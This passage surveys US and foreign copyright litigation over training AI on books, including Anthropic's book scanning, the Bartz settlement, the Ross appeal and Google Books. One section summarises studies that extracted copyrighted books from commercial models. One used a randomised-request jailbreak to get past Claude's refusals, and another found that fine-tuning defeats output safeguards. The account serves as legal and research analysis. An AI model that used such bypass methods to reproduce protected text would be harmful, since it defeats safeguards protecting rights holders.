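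Alsup said several times that this ruling did not address infringing outputs, because the authors had not alleged that Claude ever gave a user an infringing copy of their work. Anthropic ran software that filtered what users sent to the model and what it sent back. He wrote that the authors "would have a different case" if infringing text had reached users, and that they remained free to bring one.

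### One novel in four forms

Anthropic's library held five pirated copies of *The Herd* and at least one scan of a printed copy. The table shows how Alsup's reasoning would apply to each way a developer could obtain the novel.

| Form | Who is paid | What the buyer may do | Keeping a digital copy | Training on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New hardback | Bookseller, publisher and author | Read, lend, resell or destroy it | Fair use, if the scan replaces the paper and stays inside the company | Fair use |
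| Used paperback | The dealer | The same | The same | Fair use |
| Retail e-book | Retailer, publisher and author | What the licence permits, usually personal reading | Not decided, and the licence may forbid extra copies | Probably fair use, but possibly a breach of contract |
| Pirate file | Nobody | Nothing | Not fair use | Fair use, though the download was not |

Judge Alsup's reasoning depends on Anthropic owning a lawful copy, so it applies equally to new and second-hand books, even though the author earns a royalty only when a book is sold new.

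Buying an e-book pays the author but is legally the most difficult of the three lawful options. The buyer usually gets only a licence, which carries no first sale rights. A developer that copied the file for training might defeat a copyright claim but still face a claim for breaking the licence. Many e-books are also encrypted, and Section 1201 of the Copyright Act separately forbids breaking the encryption. Courts disagree about how far that rule applies when the copying itself would be lawful.

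Buying the books had little to do with the training ruling. Alsup found the training copies fair without asking whether each one came from a scan or a shadow library. But Anthropic could not defend downloading pirated files and keeping them in a permanent library. Buying *The Herd* later did not cancel that infringement, though Alsup thought it might reduce the damages.

In a passage that has since caused argument, he also doubted that any company could justify downloading a pirated book it could have bought, even if it used the file at once for training and then deleted it. He said he did not need to decide the case on that basis, because Anthropic had kept everything. In Meta's case, Judge Vince Chhabria instead judged the downloads by their purpose, which was training. The two judges agreed that training was transformative but disagreed about whether a developer has to start with a lawful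 copy.

### Is training like reading?

Critics attack Alsup's comparison with human readers more than any other part of his reasoning. The comparison supports his point that Claude may learn style and technique from a novel, since nobody owns those. It is a weaker justification for the copying, because a person who reads a paperback makes no copy in the legal sense and so needs no defence, while a developer makes many copies of every book it trains on.

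The US Copyright Office had made a similar point in May 2025, six weeks before the ruling, in the pre-publication version of a report on generative AI training. The Office wrote that a student could not copy every book in a library and defend it as personal education. It added that people keep only imperfect impressions of what they read, whereas training starts from perfect copies that software can analyse almost instantly. Judges do not have to follow the report.

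Scale makes the comparison weaker still. Someone who reads 50 books a year for 60 years reads 3,000. A developer using even the smaller selections Alsup described trains on hundreds of thousands, then sells the resulting skill to millions of customers at once. Chhabria objected to the comparison because teaching children to write does not produce a machine that one person can use to generate countless competing books.

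Alsup could reply, correctly, that copyright has never limited how much anyone may learn or how many people they may teach. But that doesn't settle whether the law should count the effect on authors when the learner is a commercial product. The judges disagreed most over that effect.

### Could AI text flood the market for books?

The authors suing Anthropic argued that training would lead to an explosion of works competing with theirs. Alsup assumed this was true but gave it no weight. He reasoned that teaching schoolchildren to write well would have the same result, and that the Copyright Act does not protect authors from competition.

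Chhabria ruled on the thirteen authors' suit against Meta, *Kadrey v. Meta*, on 25 June 2025. He too found the use highly transformative. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), a summary by a site that tracks AI copyright cases, this meant the authors had to win decisively on market harm. They lost because they offered almost no evidence of it. Chhabria said these authors had "made the wrong arguments" and stressed that he was not declaring Meta's training lawful in general.

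He thought they should have argued market dilution. Under this argument, a model may harm authors without copying any of their sentences if it lets people produce so many similar books that each human author sells fewer. For example, if readers buy a million cosy mysteries a year, spread evenly over 2,000 titles, each title sells 500 copies. If AI users then add 2,000 equally popular titles and readers still buy a million copies, each title sells 250. Every human author loses half her sales, even though no AI title infringes any particular mystery.

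Chhabria expected dilution to hurt lesser-known writers and formulaic genres most, because readers who want a book by a famous novelist will probably not accept a substitute. The Copyright Office had reached a similar position in its report, with romance novels as an example. It admitted that the theory was "uncharted territory" but argued that the Copyright Act requires judges to consider the effect of a use on the market, without limiting that to sales lost to copies.

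Part of this theory has some experimental support. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon had trained writers and AI models imitate 50 well-known authors in short passages. Expert readers strongly preferred the human versions when the models worked from ordinary prompts. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on an author's complete works, expert readers preferred the AI versions for both style and quality. Fine-tuning and generating the text cost a median of $81 per author. However, the passages were no longer than about 450 words, and the study measured preferences, not sales.

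Opponents object to the theory itself. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, an article in the Houston Law Review, calls it new and untested, and criticises the Office for finding harm in works that do not infringe and merely belong to the same genre. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, filed a joint brief with Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition whose partners include AI developers. They argue that copyright exists to prevent infringement, not creative competition. They note that portrait painters once feared the camera, but photography revived painted portraits and gave artists reproductions to sell. If AI calls for new rules, they want Congress to write them.

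The photography example is weaker than it looks, because a camera maker did not need to copy thousands of portraits to build a camera. The objection about competition is stronger, because if a human novelist studied 100 thrillers and wrote a better one, the other authors would have no claim, however many sales they lost. To treat Claude differently from the novelist, a judge has to regard the copying during training as the cause of the competition.

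It will be hard to prove that training on particular books caused a flood of AI thrillers. If a developer left out every book by the authors who sued and its model wrote thrillers just as well, the flood would be the same, so those books would not have caused it. Authors can answer that, under the market factor, courts consider what would happen if everyone behaved as the defendant did. On that test, the right comparison is a model trained without any unlicensed books. Researchers have built small models without unlicensed text, but nobody has shown how well a leading model trained that way would write a novel.

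### Does a lost licence fee count as harm?

The authors also claimed that because publishers now sell training licences, a developer that trains without one takes money from them. HarperCollins's deal, at a reported $5,000 a title, shows that at least some buyers will pay.

Anthropic replied that the cost of negotiating would exceed any benefit. Alsup assumed the authors were right that a licensing market could develop, but he held that the Copyright Act does not entitle them to that market. Chhabria also rejected the claim, as circular. An author could offer a licence for almost any fair use, such as quoting a line in a review. If the missing fee counted as harm, the reviewer would harm the market simply by not paying for the quotation.

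Courts have partly avoided this circularity by counting only fees from markets that already exist or are likely to develop. In the *Texaco* appeal, the Second Circuit counted the photocopying fees that scientific publishers had lost, because a licensing system was already in place. The Copyright Office wants judges to treat training the same way where licences are available or feasible. Mondaq's *Copying Westlaw Headnotes to Train AI Legal Search Competitor* explains that Stephanos Bibas, the judge in the original Ross case, also recognised a potential market for AI training data. In the appeal that followed, the AI Coalition for Data Integrity and other creators' groups argued that such a market was already established.

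On this approach, each licensing deal an AI company signs strengthens the authors' case. A judge who follows Alsup would still say that a developer owes no fee for a use that is fair on other grounds. Even a working licensing market might cover only part of what Anthropic bought, since finding the copyright owner of a forgotten 1970s manual may cost more than the licence is worth.

### How much of a book can a model repeat?

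Alsup's limit makes memorisation important. If a model gives users long passages from a novel, the author has the different case he described.

Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues measured this in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (2025). They gave models 50-token passages, each a few lines long, from throughout a book and calculated the probability that a model would continue with exactly the next 50 tokens. For passages covering 42 per cent of the first *Harry Potter* novel, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had at least an even chance of getting all 50 right. That requires an average probability of about 98.6 per cent for each correct token (0.986^50 ≈ 0.5), which is too high to be explained by chance.

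The results varied widely between books and models. An earlier Llama model of similar size had memorised about 4 per cent of the same novel. Llama 3.1 had memorised only 0.13 per cent of *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, the first-named author in the case against Meta. Websites often quote *Harry Potter*, so a model is trained on many passages repeatedly even if its developer removes duplicate copies of the book. Most authors are much closer to Kadrey's position. His result fits the evidence before Chhabria that Llama would not reproduce more than about 50 words from any of the authors' books.

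Those experiments used models that anyone can download and examine. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested commercial services, including Claude. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue, and then kept asking for more. When a model refused, they used a jailbreak, a way of getting round its safeguards, which involved trying many randomly altered versions of the request until one worked.

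| Model | Share of the first *Harry Potter* novel recovered almost word for word | Jailbreak used |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, while the authors' lawsuit was under way. The result therefore casts doubt on Alsup's statement that Anthropic's software ensured no infringing text reached users, though he relied on the evidence he had, which the authors had not challenged. The researchers also had to bypass Claude's safeguards, and they recovered much less of most other books they tried. For an ordinary reader, buying *Harry Potter* would be easier than extracting it from Claude. Still, an author whose book Claude could reproduce would now have evidence that Bartz, Graeber and Johnson did not offer.

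Filters may also fail when a customer trains a model further. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues reported fine-tuning three commercial models to turn plot summaries into full prose. The models then reproduced up to 85 to 90 per cent of some copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning material. The prompts described scenes without quoting them, so the models must have memorised the wording during their original training, and the safeguards had hidden it without removing it.

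None of these studies shows where a model got the text. Claude could have learned *Harry Potter* from a pirated file, a scanned paperback or quotations on the web. The source may not matter much for a claim about Claude's output, since buying a paperback doesn't give a company the right to distribute its text to the public.

### The appeal in Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The first federal appeals court to rule on AI training and fair use decided against the developer. In that case, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, the developer was a start-up that wanted to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in a court opinion.

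Ross's contractors used thousands of headnotes to write questions for about 25,000 training memos. Each memo paired a question with four to six passages from court opinions, graded by how well they answered it. The finished tool took a lawyer's question and returned passages from the opinions, which anyone may copy, and never showed users a headnote.

On 29 September 2026, in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, held that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Westlaw used headnotes to help lawyers find relevant law, and Ross used them to build a tool that did the same. The court accepted that training was an intermediate step, which arguably made the use slightly different, but it found the use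 "minimally transformative at best" (quoted in TechSpot, *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026).

*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the rest of the court's reasoning. Ross could have written its questions from some ten million free court opinions, but it used headnotes because they were quicker. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote. The court also found that the market factor weighed against Ross, because Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw. Its adverts compared the two products, and some law firms had switched.

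Claude differs from Ross's tool in ways that helped Anthropic before Judge Alsup. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, listed several differences before the hearing: Ross's AI was not generative, the headnotes were less creative than books, and Ross and Thomson Reuters competed more directly. The Third Circuit also pointed out that Ross's system created no new expression.

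The Third Circuit's method could still cause trouble for Anthropic, because the judges looked beyond the training to the purpose of the finished product. Most of Claude's uses, such as fixing computer code, do not replace a thriller. But Claude can also write fiction, and Anthropic valued books above all for their good writing. A judge following the Third Circuit could decide that training on novels to write stories has much the same purpose as the novels. If so, Anthropic's ability to train without books, at greater expense, would count against it much more than it did with Alsup.

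Lawyers disagree about the decision. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, gives the Copyright Alliance's view. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the ruling a disservice to fair use and argues that the judges misapplied merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. The decision does not bind judges in California, but copyright lawyers expect other courts to test its reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

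### The cases in California

*In re Mosaic LLM Litigation* is a closer test of Alsup's reasoning. In that case, authors are suing the software company Databricks and its subsidiary MosaicML over Books3, a pirated collection that Anthropic also downloaded. Judge Charles Breyer moved the summary judgment hearing from 30 October to 18 December 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026).

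The authors there rely on Alsup's remarks about piracy to argue that a transformative purpose cannot help a developer that did not license or otherwise lawfully obtain the copies in its training set. The Electronic Frontier Foundation replies that Alsup expressly left this question undecided, and that downloading a book for a fair purpose is itself fair. If Breyer sides with the authors, having a lawful copy will become a condition of training, and Anthropic's decision to buy books will look much wiser. Even then, a developer that bought its books would still have to show that its training was fair use.

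Music publishers are also suing Anthropic over song lyrics, in a case where the text Claude produces is in dispute. At one hearing the judge seemed open to the company's defence and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At a later hearing she called its fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the kinds of output involved, Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports. Her difficulty suggests that Alsup's task was much simpler because his case involved no disputed output.

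The authors who lost to Meta have asked Chhabria for permission to appeal, arguing that judges have already reached different answers (Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*). The Ninth Circuit would hear the appeal, and its decision would bind both Alsup's former court and Breyer's.

### The law outside the United States

Many other countries have specific exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, so their courts would not necessarily ask whether training is transformative. These countries' laws differ on whether buying a book helps establish a right to train on it.

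In the European Union, buying a book gives a right to train AI on it unless the copyright owner has opted out. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone, including a company, copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them. A bought paperback should meet that condition, unlike a pirated file. Opt-outs for online material must be in a form that software can read. For a printed book, the directive's preamble suggests that a contract or a public declaration can be enough. In 2024, Penguin Random House began adding a notice to its copyright pages that reserves its books from the exception. An old paperback has no such notice, though its publisher may have made a declaration elsewhere.

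The exception also lets a company keep its copies only as long as it needs them for mining. Anthropic's plan to store every book forever would be hard to fit within that limit. The EU's AI Act also requires companies offering general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for respecting opt-outs, and its preamble says the requirement should apply wherever the training took place.

In the United Kingdom, a company that bought a book would normally still need a licence to train a commercial chatbot on it. Section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act allows people with lawful access to a work to analyse it by computer, but only for non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed an exception that rights holders could opt out of, like the EU's, but ministers backed away from it after protests from writers and musicians. The licence requirement applies to copying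 in the United Kingdom, so a developer can avoid it by scanning and training elsewhere.

European courts have also disagreed about whether a trained model is a copy. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over nine German songs, holding that the lyrics its models had memorised were copies and that the mining exception did not cover them. A week earlier, the High Court in London had decided in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that an image model was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the pictures it was trained on. If the Munich view prevails, even a developer that bought every book and respected every opt-out could infringe copyright if its model memorised a book.

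Japan has the most permissive rule of the four, and it does not depend on a purchase. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act allows copying for purposes other than enjoying the thoughts or feelings a work expresses, including commercial data analysis. Copyright owners cannot opt out. The exception does not apply where the copying would unreasonably harm the copyright owner, and government guidance from 2024 also excludes training that aims to reproduce the creative expression in particular works. A developer in Japan could therefore train on *The Herd* to improve a model's general command of language, but not to make it write passages from the novel.

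## What the $1.5 billion settlement covered

The $1.5 billion settlement paid copyright owners for books that Anthropic downloaded from two shadow libraries, LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror. It did not cover the printed books that the company cut up and scanned, because Judge Alsup had already ruled that the scanning was fair use.

News reports often blur what the settlement covered. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, calls the money a price on "the pirated text used to train its Claude AI models". But Alsup had allowed the training too, leaving only the downloading and keeping of pirated files for trial. UC Press, the University of California's publisher, more accurately tells its authors that the settlement excludes books that Anthropic bought, stripped and scanned. The settlement still affects some scanned books, because copyright owners who stayed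 in it gave up certain claims over scanning.

### Why the pirated library was not fair use

Alsup had already treated the pirated library as a use separate from training, so he applied the four fair use factors to it separately. All four weighed against Anthropic. He found that the company had offered no justification for the library except its "pocketbook and convenience". The creative nature of the books again counted against it. Because Anthropic had no right to hold these copies, almost any amount of copying was too much. Each file also replaced a book the company could have bought, so the authors lost a sale each time.

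Alsup wrote that Anthropic's later purchase of a print copy "will not absolve it of liability for the theft", because the company had already infringed the copyright by downloading the book. He left damages for a trial, including whether Anthropic had infringed wilfully.

### Who was in the class

A judge can certify a class only if the questions its members share outweigh the ones that differ from person to person. Copyright suits often fail this test, since each owner normally has to prove that the copyright is valid and that he or she owns it. Alsup avoided much of this problem by limiting the class to books whose records could answer those questions. Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), a book has to meet four conditions:

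- **An ISBN or ASIN.** An ASIN is Amazon's equivalent of an ISBN. Either number helps to match a pirated file to a copyright registration.
- **US registration within five years of first publication.** The law then presumes that the copyright is valid and that the facts on the certificate are true.
- **Registration before the download, or within three months of publication.** Owners who register later generally cannot claim statutory damages, which are fixed sums that need no proof of loss. The agreement sets the download date at 10 August 2022 for every book.
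- **A place on the Works List.** The two sides drew up this list of the books the settlement covers.

A novel published in 2019 could therefore qualify if Anthropic downloaded it and its publisher registered it in 2020, but not if the publisher registered it only in 2023.

These conditions excluded most of what Anthropic had downloaded. The company downloaded about seven million copies, but the Works List has 482,460 works. Duplicates explain part of the difference. One objector, a Professor Bishop, argued that the settlement excluded more than two million foreign and other works without US registration, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026*.

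The class also left out books that Anthropic had only in Books3 or as scans. The authors had proposed a second class for owners of scanned books, but Alsup did not certify it. His fair use ruling, less than four weeks earlier, had left those owners with no claim to take to trial. The three authors could have appealed that ruling once the case ended, but they gave up that chance by settling.

### Why Anthropic settled after winning on training

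The training ruling did not reduce the damages for the downloads, and the class made those damages potentially very large. Statutory damages normally range from $750 to $30,000 per work, but can fall to $200 if the infringement was innocent or rise to $150,000 if it was wilful. For 482,460 works, the ordinary minimum is about $362 million and the wilful maximum about $72 billion.

A jury was unlikely to award the maximum, but even a twentieth of it would have been $3.6 billion. The lawyers for the class could also have shown jurors messages such as "zlibrary my beloved".

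Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit to review the class certification. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Seeks Appeal of Authors’ Class in AI Training Dispute* (2025) reported that the company complained of "inordinate pressure on Anthropic to settle notwithstanding the merits". On 26 August 2025, Anthropic asked the court to pause the matter because the two sides had signed a term sheet, according to IPWatchdog's *Anthropic Settlement with Authors Could Set an AI Industry Precedent* (2025). The Ninth Circuit therefore never decided whether the class was proper.

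The authors also had good reasons to settle. If the Ninth Circuit had broken up the class, most copyright owners would have had to sue alone, which costs far more than a typical award for one book. Judges may also reduce a multi-billion-dollar award of statutory damages for violating due process, a risk Judge Martínez-Olguín cited when she approved the settlement.

### What each book received

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. Judge Martínez-Olguín allowed deductions of about $122.5 million for lawyers' fees, expenses, a reserve for future costs, and awards to the three class representatives. By September, owners had claimed 449,731 of the listed works, or 93 per cent. The table leaves out interest.

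| | Total | Per listed work | Per claimed work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deductions | $1.5 billion | $3,109 | $3,335 |
| After deductions | $1.378 billion | $2,855 | $3,063 |

The last column better shows what owners receive, because unclaimed money goes to those who filed claims. The settlement pays once per work, however many pirated copies Anthropic had, so *The Feather Thief* counts once even though the company had four copies.

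Anthropic is paying in instalments and had paid $1.05 billion by 19 August 2026. Class Counsel, the lawyers the court appointed for the class, put the first payment at about $2,203.56 per work in their *Status Report* (2026), based on that amount. The remaining $450 million should add about $930 per work, plus interest. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website listed the first payments for the week of 23 November, and Faisal reported that week that they had begun to arrive.

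Anthropic owes the last instalment by 25 September 2027, or within 30 days of closing a public offering that raises at least $10 billion. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had closed its offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, worth about $93.5 billion, so the instalment is due by 20 December 2026.

Authors often have to share the payment. For a traditionally published book, the default is an even split with the publisher, according to Faisal, which would leave the author with a little over $1,500. Owners can instead follow the split in their contract, and educational works have no default split. A court-appointed special master settles disputes the owners cannot resolve.

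### The hearing and the objections

Class members and others filed 54 objections or comments. The class's lawyers argued that many objections broke the procedural rules, but Martínez-Olguín agreed to consider any that were on the docket by 14 May 2026, the day of the approval hearing. The court had been slow to docket some, and the lawyers had known of others and chosen not to file them. She then overruled all the objections on other grounds.

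Two objectors complained that owners had too little time to decide whether to leave the settlement, partly because some court papers stayed sealed until 21 January 2026. The deadline for leaving was 9 February, 13 days after the Washington Post revealed the name Project Panama. Martínez-Olguín replied that Alsup's published orders had already given owners enough facts. That is a fair answer about the scanning, which Alsup's fair use order had described seven months earlier.

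Another objector asked the judge to stop Anthropic from training on scanned books, but she ruled that this was beyond the scope of the settlement. Others, including eight Italian publishers, wanted the class or the Works List expanded. She answered that people outside the class could not object and that the settlement left their claims intact. Those claims may be hard to pursue because, without timely US registration, an owner generally has to prove an actual loss, which for one pirated book may be little more than the price of a copy.

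Many objectors thought $1.5 billion was too low. Martínez-Olguín found that they had not realistically accounted for the risk of losing at trial or on appeal. Only 350 valid requests to leave the settlement arrived on time, covering 1,802 works. That suggests most owners were willing to accept the money, though some may have ignored the notice.

### The lawyers' fees and the appeals

Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* expected a quarter of the money to go to lawyers, the most they could request under the agreement. The lawyers first asked for 20 per cent and then for 12.5 per cent, or $187.5 million. Martínez-Olguín awarded $101.6 million, nearly 6.8 per cent. She started with the value of their actual and projected hours at their normal rates, about $27.1 million, and multiplied it by 3.75 to reflect the result and the risk they had taken. She cut the awards for the three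 class representatives from the requested $50,000 to $15,000 each.

Other law firms that had worked with authors and publishers received no fees, and some appealed. *Attorneys In Anthropic Settlement File Appeal Over Fee-Sharing* (Cader, 2026) reports that the publishers' lawyers said they would focus on fees, but their notice was worded as an appeal against the whole judgment. The lawyers for the class said in their September report that both appeals concerned only fees and that no class member had appealed in time, so the two sides agreed that the settlement had taken effect. The appeals could change who gets the fee money but are unlikely to undo the settlement.

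### What Anthropic had to delete

Anthropic agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror, and any copies made from them, within 30 days of the final judgment. It must confirm the destruction in writing to the class's lawyers. It may keep files it is legally required to preserve, which could include evidence for other lawsuits.

Under the agreement, Anthropic also "will not delete any scanned copies of the works", so it can keep its scan of *The Feather Thief* after it destroys the four pirated copies. It doesn't have to delete or retrain any model either.

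In the agreement, Anthropic stated that it had not used any part of the two collections to train a commercially released language model. The statement does not cover Books3 or any model that Anthropic never released, so it is consistent with the evidence that Anthropic trained on pirated books.

### What owners gave up

In the settlement's release, owners give up claims over Anthropic's past "torrenting" and "scanning, retention, and use" of every book on the Works List, including use in training. An owner who was paid for a pirated copy therefore also gave up any claim over Anthropic's past scanning of the same book. The release does not cover books that Anthropic scanned but that are not on the list.

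| Book | Payment | Claims over past scanning and training |
|---|---|---|
| On the Works List, and the owner stayed in | Yes, if the owner filed a claim | Given up |
| On the Works List, but the owner opted out | No | Kept |
| Pirated, but not on the Works List | No | Kept |
| Bought and scanned, but never pirated | No | Kept |

Owners stayed in the class unless they opted out. Roughly 31,000 listed works had neither a claim for payment nor a valid opt-out request, so their owners gave up the legal claims the settlement covered and received nothing.

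The settlement did not cover Andrea Bartz's *The Spare Room*, for example, because Anthropic had it only as a scan. The book came out in 2023, after the company's last download. Another author in this position could still sue over the scanning, but Bartz probably cannot, because Martínez-Olguín dismissed the authors' whole lawsuit with prejudice, which bars them from bringing the same claims again.

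Keeping a claim over scanning does not make it a strong one. An owner would have to persuade another judge to disagree with Alsup.

### The claims that remain

Owners in the settlement kept several kinds of claim, even for books on the Works List.

Rightsholders can sue over anything Claude writes that copies their books, regardless of when it was written, and over anything Anthropic did after 25 August 2025. If the company trained a new model on a scanned novel in 2026, for example, the settlement's release would not protect it, and it would have to rely on fair use again. Under the agreement, the release is not a licence to download, scan or train on any book.

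The release protects only Anthropic, its subsidiaries, and their principals, employees and representatives. It does not protect other AI companies that downloaded the same files. To be protected, a scanning contractor would have to argue that it was one of Anthropic's representatives.

Anthropic told investors in its October 2026 IPO prospectus that courts had not "authoritatively resolved" how copyright law applies to training AI models, according to *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026).

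Some authors sued separately. John Carreyrou, the journalist who wrote *Bad Blood*, and five other writers sued Anthropic and several other AI companies in December 2025. They complained that the settlement paid only about 2 per cent of the $150,000 maximum. Kwon and other authors who had opted out sued the day after the approval hearing, and their suit also covers the scanning.

Anthropic could still be sued over the pirated books on the list whose owners opted out, but this risk was much smaller than the one it settled. If the owners who opted out on time sued over all 1,802 of their works and won the maximum statutory damages for wilful infringement, Anthropic would owe them about $270 million, less than a fifth of what it agreed to pay the class.

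## How the project compares with Google Books

Google borrowed books from libraries, photographed them without cutting the bindings, returned them and let the public search the text. Anthropic bought its books, discarded the paper and kept the scans inside the company. American judges found the scanning in both projects to be fair use, though for different reasons. Google's defence relied largely on the search service it gave the public, while Anthropic's relied largely on its not having shared the scans.

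### How Google scanned a library

According to Google's own history of Google Books, co-founder Larry Page and product manager Marissa Mayer took 40 minutes in an early test to turn the pages of a 300-page book in time with a metronome. Page then approached the University of Michigan, where he had studied. The estimate for scanning its seven million volumes was 1,000 years, and Page told the university's president that Google could help do it in six.

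In December 2004 Google announced agreements with Michigan, Harvard, Stanford, Oxford and the New York Public Library. According to the magazine Fine Books & Collections, these libraries held more than 57 million books and at first committed about 10 million. The magazine calculated that Michigan's six-year schedule would require scanning about 800,000 pages a day. The lower end of the scanning proposal for Anthropic implies the same rate.

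James Somers wrote in an Atlantic article excerpted by Longreads (2017) that trucks brought books to Google's scanning centres every weekday. Operators sat at a few dozen stations that Google had built. A motorised cradle adjusted to the spine and held the book under lights and cameras while the operator turned the pages. Each station photographed 1,000 pages an hour, so a 300-page book took 18 minutes. Running day and night, 33 or 34 stations could have kept up with the Michigan schedule.

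The pages of an open book curve towards the spine, so the lines of print look bent in a photograph. In 2009 Google patented a way to correct this without pressing the pages under glass or cutting off the binding. Two cameras and infrared light are used to build a three-dimensional model of the page, and software then flattens the image.

This did not work for the most fragile books, which librarians scanned by hand at up to 600 pages a day, according to History News Network's *Scanning World's Every Book, Including Oldest Bible*. A Google station could photograph 600 pages in 36 minutes.

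Somers wrote in *Torching the Modern-Day Library of Alexandria* that Google had scanned about 25 million books in just over a decade, at an estimated cost of $400 million. That is $16 a book, within the rough range of $10 to $20 a book for Anthropic. But Anthropic's figure includes buying the book, and Google's covers work done years earlier, when wages were lower. Cutting books apart to scan them was therefore probably much cheaper than Google's method, though Google's was not prohibitively expensive.

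Anthropic wanted to scan two million books in six months. At eight hours a day, that would have taken about 410 of Google's scanning stations, compared with 23 fast sheet-fed scanners.

Google's scanning later slowed. Slashdot's *How Google Book Search Got Lost* summarises a 2017 article which found that the project had lost momentum during a decade of lawsuits, although staff were still adding books. In 2019 Google said the collection held more than 40 million books in over 400 languages, a total that includes books supplied by publishers.

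### Turvey's move from Google to Anthropic

Tom Turvey, Google's former head of partnerships for book scanning, helped create Google Books two decades before he joined Anthropic, according to the Washington Post report quoted by infoDOCKET (2026). Publishers also supplied books directly to Google and chose how many pages readers could see. By early 2012 this programme had about 2.5 million books from some 45,000 rights holders. Turvey therefore came from a project that had used both permission and fair use on a very large scale.

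In February 2024, Erin Somers (2024) reported in *People 2/22*, a column in the publishing trade newsletter Publishers Lunch, that he had joined Anthropic as vice president for product partnerships. She quoted his LinkedIn post about building products to "empower journalists, publishers, and audiences". The announcement did not mention buying or scanning books.

Anthropic's estimate that the world has about 130 million books may also have come from Google, which counted 129,864,880 in 2010 and said it intended to scan them all.

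### What the court allowed Google to do

Many of the library books were still in copyright, and Google had not asked the authors for permission. The Authors Guild and several writers sued in September 2005, and five publishers sued a month later. In 2008 the two sides proposed a settlement worth $125 million. Google would have paid at least $60 for each book it had already scanned, shown readers up to a fifth of many books for free, and sold access to the rest. Judge Denny Chin rejected a revised version in March 2011 because it would have let Google exploit whole books without the copyright owners' permission.

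With no settlement, the courts had to decide whether Google's scanning was fair use. Chin ruled for Google in 2013, and the Second Circuit upheld his decision on 16 October 2015. Judge Pierre Leval, who also decided *Texaco* and *ReDigi*, wrote the opinion. The Authors Guild (2015) attached it to a petition to the Supreme Court, which declined to hear the case.

Leval held that copying whole books to make them searchable was "highly transformative", because the search gave people information about a book and did not replace it. Partial copies would not have served this purpose, since searching half a book cannot show that a word appears nowhere in the whole book.

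Google also displayed snippets, strips of text about an eighth of a page high. In Leval's example, a search might find 39 mentions of "Einstein" in a book, and a snippet would show whether they referred to the physicist or a cat of that name.

The limits on snippets mattered a great deal to the result. Google showed at most three for each search term, and never more than one from the same page. Repeating the search, even from another computer, brought up the same three. Google permanently hid one snippet on every page and one whole page in ten. It showed no snippets from dictionaries, cookbooks or books of short poems, where a few lines might be all the reader wanted. It also removed any book from snippet view if the rights holder asked.

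The authors' lawyers tested these limits by paying researchers to run searches for weeks. The researchers never recovered as much as 16 per cent of a book, and mostly got scattered fragments. Leval accepted that snippets would cost authors some sales. A student who wants to know when Franklin Roosevelt caught polio can read "1921" in a snippet and never buy the biography. But copyright does not protect that fact, and Leval thought the snippets were too broken up to compete with the book.

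The authors also argued that hackers might steal the scans and put them online. Leval accepted in principle that a company could lose its fair use defence by carelessly exposing whole books. But Google kept the scans on computers cut off from the public internet, and the authors' own expert praised its systems.

Leval also approved the copies that Google gave to the libraries. Each library could download scans only of books from its own collection, and had to promise to respect copyright and keep the files secure. By the time he ruled, the libraries had downloaded at least 2.7 million scans.

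### Why the case was close to the limit

Leval began by writing that the dispute "tests the boundaries of fair use". He didn't explain the phrase, but Google, a very profitable company, had copied tens of millions of whole books without permission, shown parts of them to anyone who searched, and given complete copies to other institutions.

His approval also depended on how Google ran the service at the time. If readers could have used snippets to assemble a continuous 16 per cent of a book, he wrote, that would have raised "a very different question". And if Google had made the full digitised books available to the public, the authors' claim "would be strong". The court ruled only on search, snippets and the libraries' copies, so its decision doesn't settle whether Google may train a language model on the same scans.

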